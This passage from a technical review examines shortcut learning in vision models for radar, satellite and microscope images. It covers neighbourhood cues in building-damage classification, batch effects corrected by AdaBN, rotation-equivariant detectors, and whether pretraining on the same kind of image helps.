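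Uneven coverage of the angles created a new shortcut. Networks trained only on images at 15 degrees recognised 22.4% of vehicles at 60 degrees. Shaya then replaced half of the images of 30 vehicle types with images at 60 degrees, but left the other ten types unchanged. At 60 degrees, accuracy on those ten types fell to 9.0%, and the networks assigned 89.5% of their images to one of the 30 types. The networks had learned to treat the new angle as a sign that a vehicle belonged to one of those 30 types, much as networks can learn to treat a hospital's scanner as a sign of disease.

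### Neighbourhoods in satellite images

Models can use satellite images from before and after a disaster to classify the damage to each building. Disasters usually damage whole streets, so the surrounding buildings predict the label. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*, tested nine models on xBD, a dataset covering 19 disasters.

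The models were 94% to 96% accurate on buildings with the same damage level as most of their neighbours, but they missed between a third and a half of the damaged buildings whose neighbours were mostly intact. Buildings that clearly differed from their neighbours made up only 3.6% of the test set, so these errors hardly affected the overall score.

To test whether isolated damage is simply harder to recognise, the team cut out buildings and pasted them, with their pixels unchanged, onto empty ground in other neighbourhoods. In disasters other than floods, the seven models tested classified 73% to 87% of intact buildings pasted among damaged ones as damaged, and recognised only 11% to 23% of damaged buildings pasted among intact ones. Pasting can leave visible edges, but these would be unlikely to push predictions in opposite directions, so the results are strong evidence that the models use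 the neighbourhood as a shortcut.

The team's remedy combines an existing model with two more classifiers. One uses only the building and a four-pixel rim around it. The other also uses the surroundings, but during training a program replaces them half the time with the surroundings of another building in the same disaster. This is a targeted augmentation, like pasting animals onto new backgrounds.

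The program multiplies the three models' probabilities for each damage level and picks the level with the highest product. Suppose there are only two levels, and the existing model gives a building a 20% probability of being damaged, the building-only classifier gives 90% and the third gives 50%. The product is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09 for "damaged" and 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.04 for "intact", so the program classifies the building as damaged.

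With each of the nine models, this removed 8% to 18% of the errors on buildings that differed from their neighbours, without lowering the overall score. Combining three ordinary models raised the overall score by a similar amount but barely reduced the errors on these buildings. The benefit therefore came from how the two classifiers were designed. However, the one with swapped surroundings also trained more often on rare cases, so the swaps may not account for the whole benefit.

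Floods are an exception because xBD defines flood damage partly by the water around a building. Removing the surroundings lowered the damage score (which runs from 0 to 1) by 0.09 for floods and by 0.01 for other disasters. Surroundings that can be a shortcut cue after an earthquake can be an intended feature after a flood, so the team uses the existing model alone for floods.

Accuracy also varies by region. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) examines models that classify land use in satellite images from five world regions. The models generally did worst in Africa, which had the second-fewest training images. Oceania had even fewer, so the number of images alone does not explain the difference.

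### Batches of microscope images

Biologists often repeat an experiment in several batches, and small differences in temperature or chemicals change how the cells look. Sypetkowski, Rezanejad and colleagues (2023) built the *RxRx1* dataset to study this problem. It contains 125,510 images of human cells from 51 batches, run at least a week apart. The task is to identify which of 1,138 genetic treatments the cells received.

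A DenseNet was 91.1% accurate when the training and test images came from the same batches, but 75.1% accurate on images from new batches. Almost every treatment appears in every batch, so the batch is not an ordinary shortcut cue. The network probably learned how each treatment looks under particular laboratory conditions.

However, the plate layout may allow a shortcut. Each batch used four plates, and the same groups of 277 treatments always shared a plate. A network that recognises a plate from training can rule out most treatments without using any features of the cells. This could account for part of the higher score on familiar batches.

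The best remedy was AdaBN, an adaptive version of batch normalisation. Batch normalisation subtracts a feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, and AdaBN calculates both separately for each experimental batch. For example, if a feature is 2 for treatment A and 4 for treatment B in one batch, but brighter staining raises the values to 12 and 14 in another, subtracting each batch's mean gives −1 and +1 in both.

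| Method | Accuracy on new batches | Accuracy on familiar batches | Batch recognised (chance: 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.1% | 91.1% | 59.2% |
| Gradient reversal | 71.2% | 89.1% | 1.8% |
| AdaBN | 87.1% | 91.1% | 16.4% |
| Both | 86.2% | 90.2% | 2.3% |

Gradient reversal, a form of adversarial training, reduced recognition of familiar batches to chance but did not improve accuracy on new ones. AdaBN removed three-quarters of the accuracy gap, even though its features still contained some batch information.

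AdaBN depends on the balanced design of RxRx1. If the second batch in the example had three images of treatment B for each one of A, its mean would be 13.5, and the values for the same treatments would become −1.5 and +0.5. The method also needs a set of images from each new batch, so it cannot correct a single image on its own.

Removing CutMix from training lowered accuracy on new batches from 75.2% to 70.8% with ordinary normalisation and from 87.1% to 80.2% with AdaBN. On UrbanCars, CutMix had strengthened the background shortcut because many patches contained no car. But in these microscope images, treated cells are spread across the picture, so a patch usually still contains cells given the treatment on its label.

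### Building rotation into the network

A ship in an aerial image can point in any direction. Ordinary convolution is equivariant to shifts but not to rotations, so developers usually train on rotated copies of the images. In *Measuring the Impact of Rotation Equivariance on Aerial Object Detection*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead built a detector that applies each filter in eight orientations. When the image turns, the responses turn with it and move to the feature maps for other orientations.

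Subsampling can break this property. If a layer keeps every second value in a row of four, it keeps the first and third. If the row is rotated by a half-turn first, the layer keeps the values that were originally fourth and second. In a row of five, it keeps the original first, third and fifth values in both cases. The team therefore added a layer that makes the width and height odd before each subsampling step.

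On three aerial datasets, the detector scored 0.3 to 1.3 points higher than RTMDet, a strong conventional detector, and used about a third as many parameters. It was also more robust to rotated test images. The accuracy gain is small, and the detectors differ in ways other than rotation equivariance. Orientation is the only cue that equivariance blocks, so a detector could still identify ships by the water around them.

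*Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) compares built-in equivariance with augmentation more directly, but it uses ordinary photographs. Training a conventional model on strongly rotated images lowered its accuracy on upright ones from 87.96% to 86.50%. The equivariant version's accuracy stayed between 88.44% and 88.58% for every amount of rotation used in training.

### Pretraining on the same kind of image

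In *Mission Critical* (2024), Rolf, Klemmer and colleagues argue that satellite data differ enough from other data to need their own methods. The evidence is mixed on whether pretraining should also use satellite images.

In *Do Satellite Tasks Need Special Pretraining?*, Vanyan, Barseghyan and colleagues (2025) compared vision transformers pretrained with the same method, iBOT, on either ImageNet or a satellite dataset of similar size. The scores in the table combine performance at full, half, quarter and eighth resolution.

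| Task | Pretrained on photographs | Pretrained on satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| Scene types (RESISC45), fine-tuned | 66.3 | 66.2 |
| Scene types (RESISC45), frozen features | 75.4 | 73.8 |
| Land use (UC Merced), fine-tuned | 86.2 | 82.9 |
| Land use (UC Merced), frozen features | 86.1 | 80.2 |
| New buildings (LEVIR-CD), fine-tuned | 63.3 | 65.2 |
| Changes between seasons (CDD), fine-tuned | 87.0 | 87.7 |

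Satellite pretraining helped slightly with detecting changes but not with classifying scenes. Augmentation helped much more. Adding reduced-resolution images to the fine-tuning data raised accuracy on UC Merced at one-eighth resolution from 38.7% to 95.7%. However, these images had the same reductions as the test images, so the result does not show that the model could handle other kinds of blur.

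Results are similar for larger models. *DINOv3* (2025) compares two versions of a seven-billion-parameter model on tasks that require labelling each pixel of a satellite image. The version pretrained on web images scored 75.9 on average, and the one pretrained on satellite images scored 75.0, though the satellite version was better at measurement tasks such as estimating depth. *Rethinking Electro-Optical Vision Foundation Models for Remote Sensing Retrieval* (2026) found that general models also transferred more reliably to new scenes when retrieving similar images.

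Results for microscope images are similar, even though their channels differ from those of photographs. *Generalization of Self-Supervised Vision Transformers for Protein Localization Across Microscopy Domains* (2026) found that a model pretrained on ImageNet located proteins in cells about as well as one pretrained on microscope images. In *Self-supervised Pretraining of Cell Segmentation Models* (2026), a model's cell outlines improved much more from starting with weights trained on photographs than from additional pretraining on cell images. Neither study tested which cues the models relied on.

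In Shaya's radar experiments, SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, matched ConvNeXt's accuracy on whole images from MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X was more accurate than ConvNeXt by 5.9 points on MSTAR and 4.2 points on ATRNet-STAR, so it had learned more from the background. In new scenes, its accuracy was 16.8%, compared with 22.8% for ConvNeXt, although the official ATRNet-STAR results rank SARATR-X above ConvNeXt.

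The pretraining task may explain the stronger background shortcut. SARATR-X learned by filling in hidden parts of radar images, most of which may show only ground, so it could have become especially good at representing ground texture. Shaya suggests this explanation but did not test it. A different pretraining task could discourage such features. The microscopy model in *MorphoCLIP* (2026) learns to give similar features to cells that received the same treatment in different wells and plates. This makes differences between plates less useful during pretraining, and it helped the model match related genes better.
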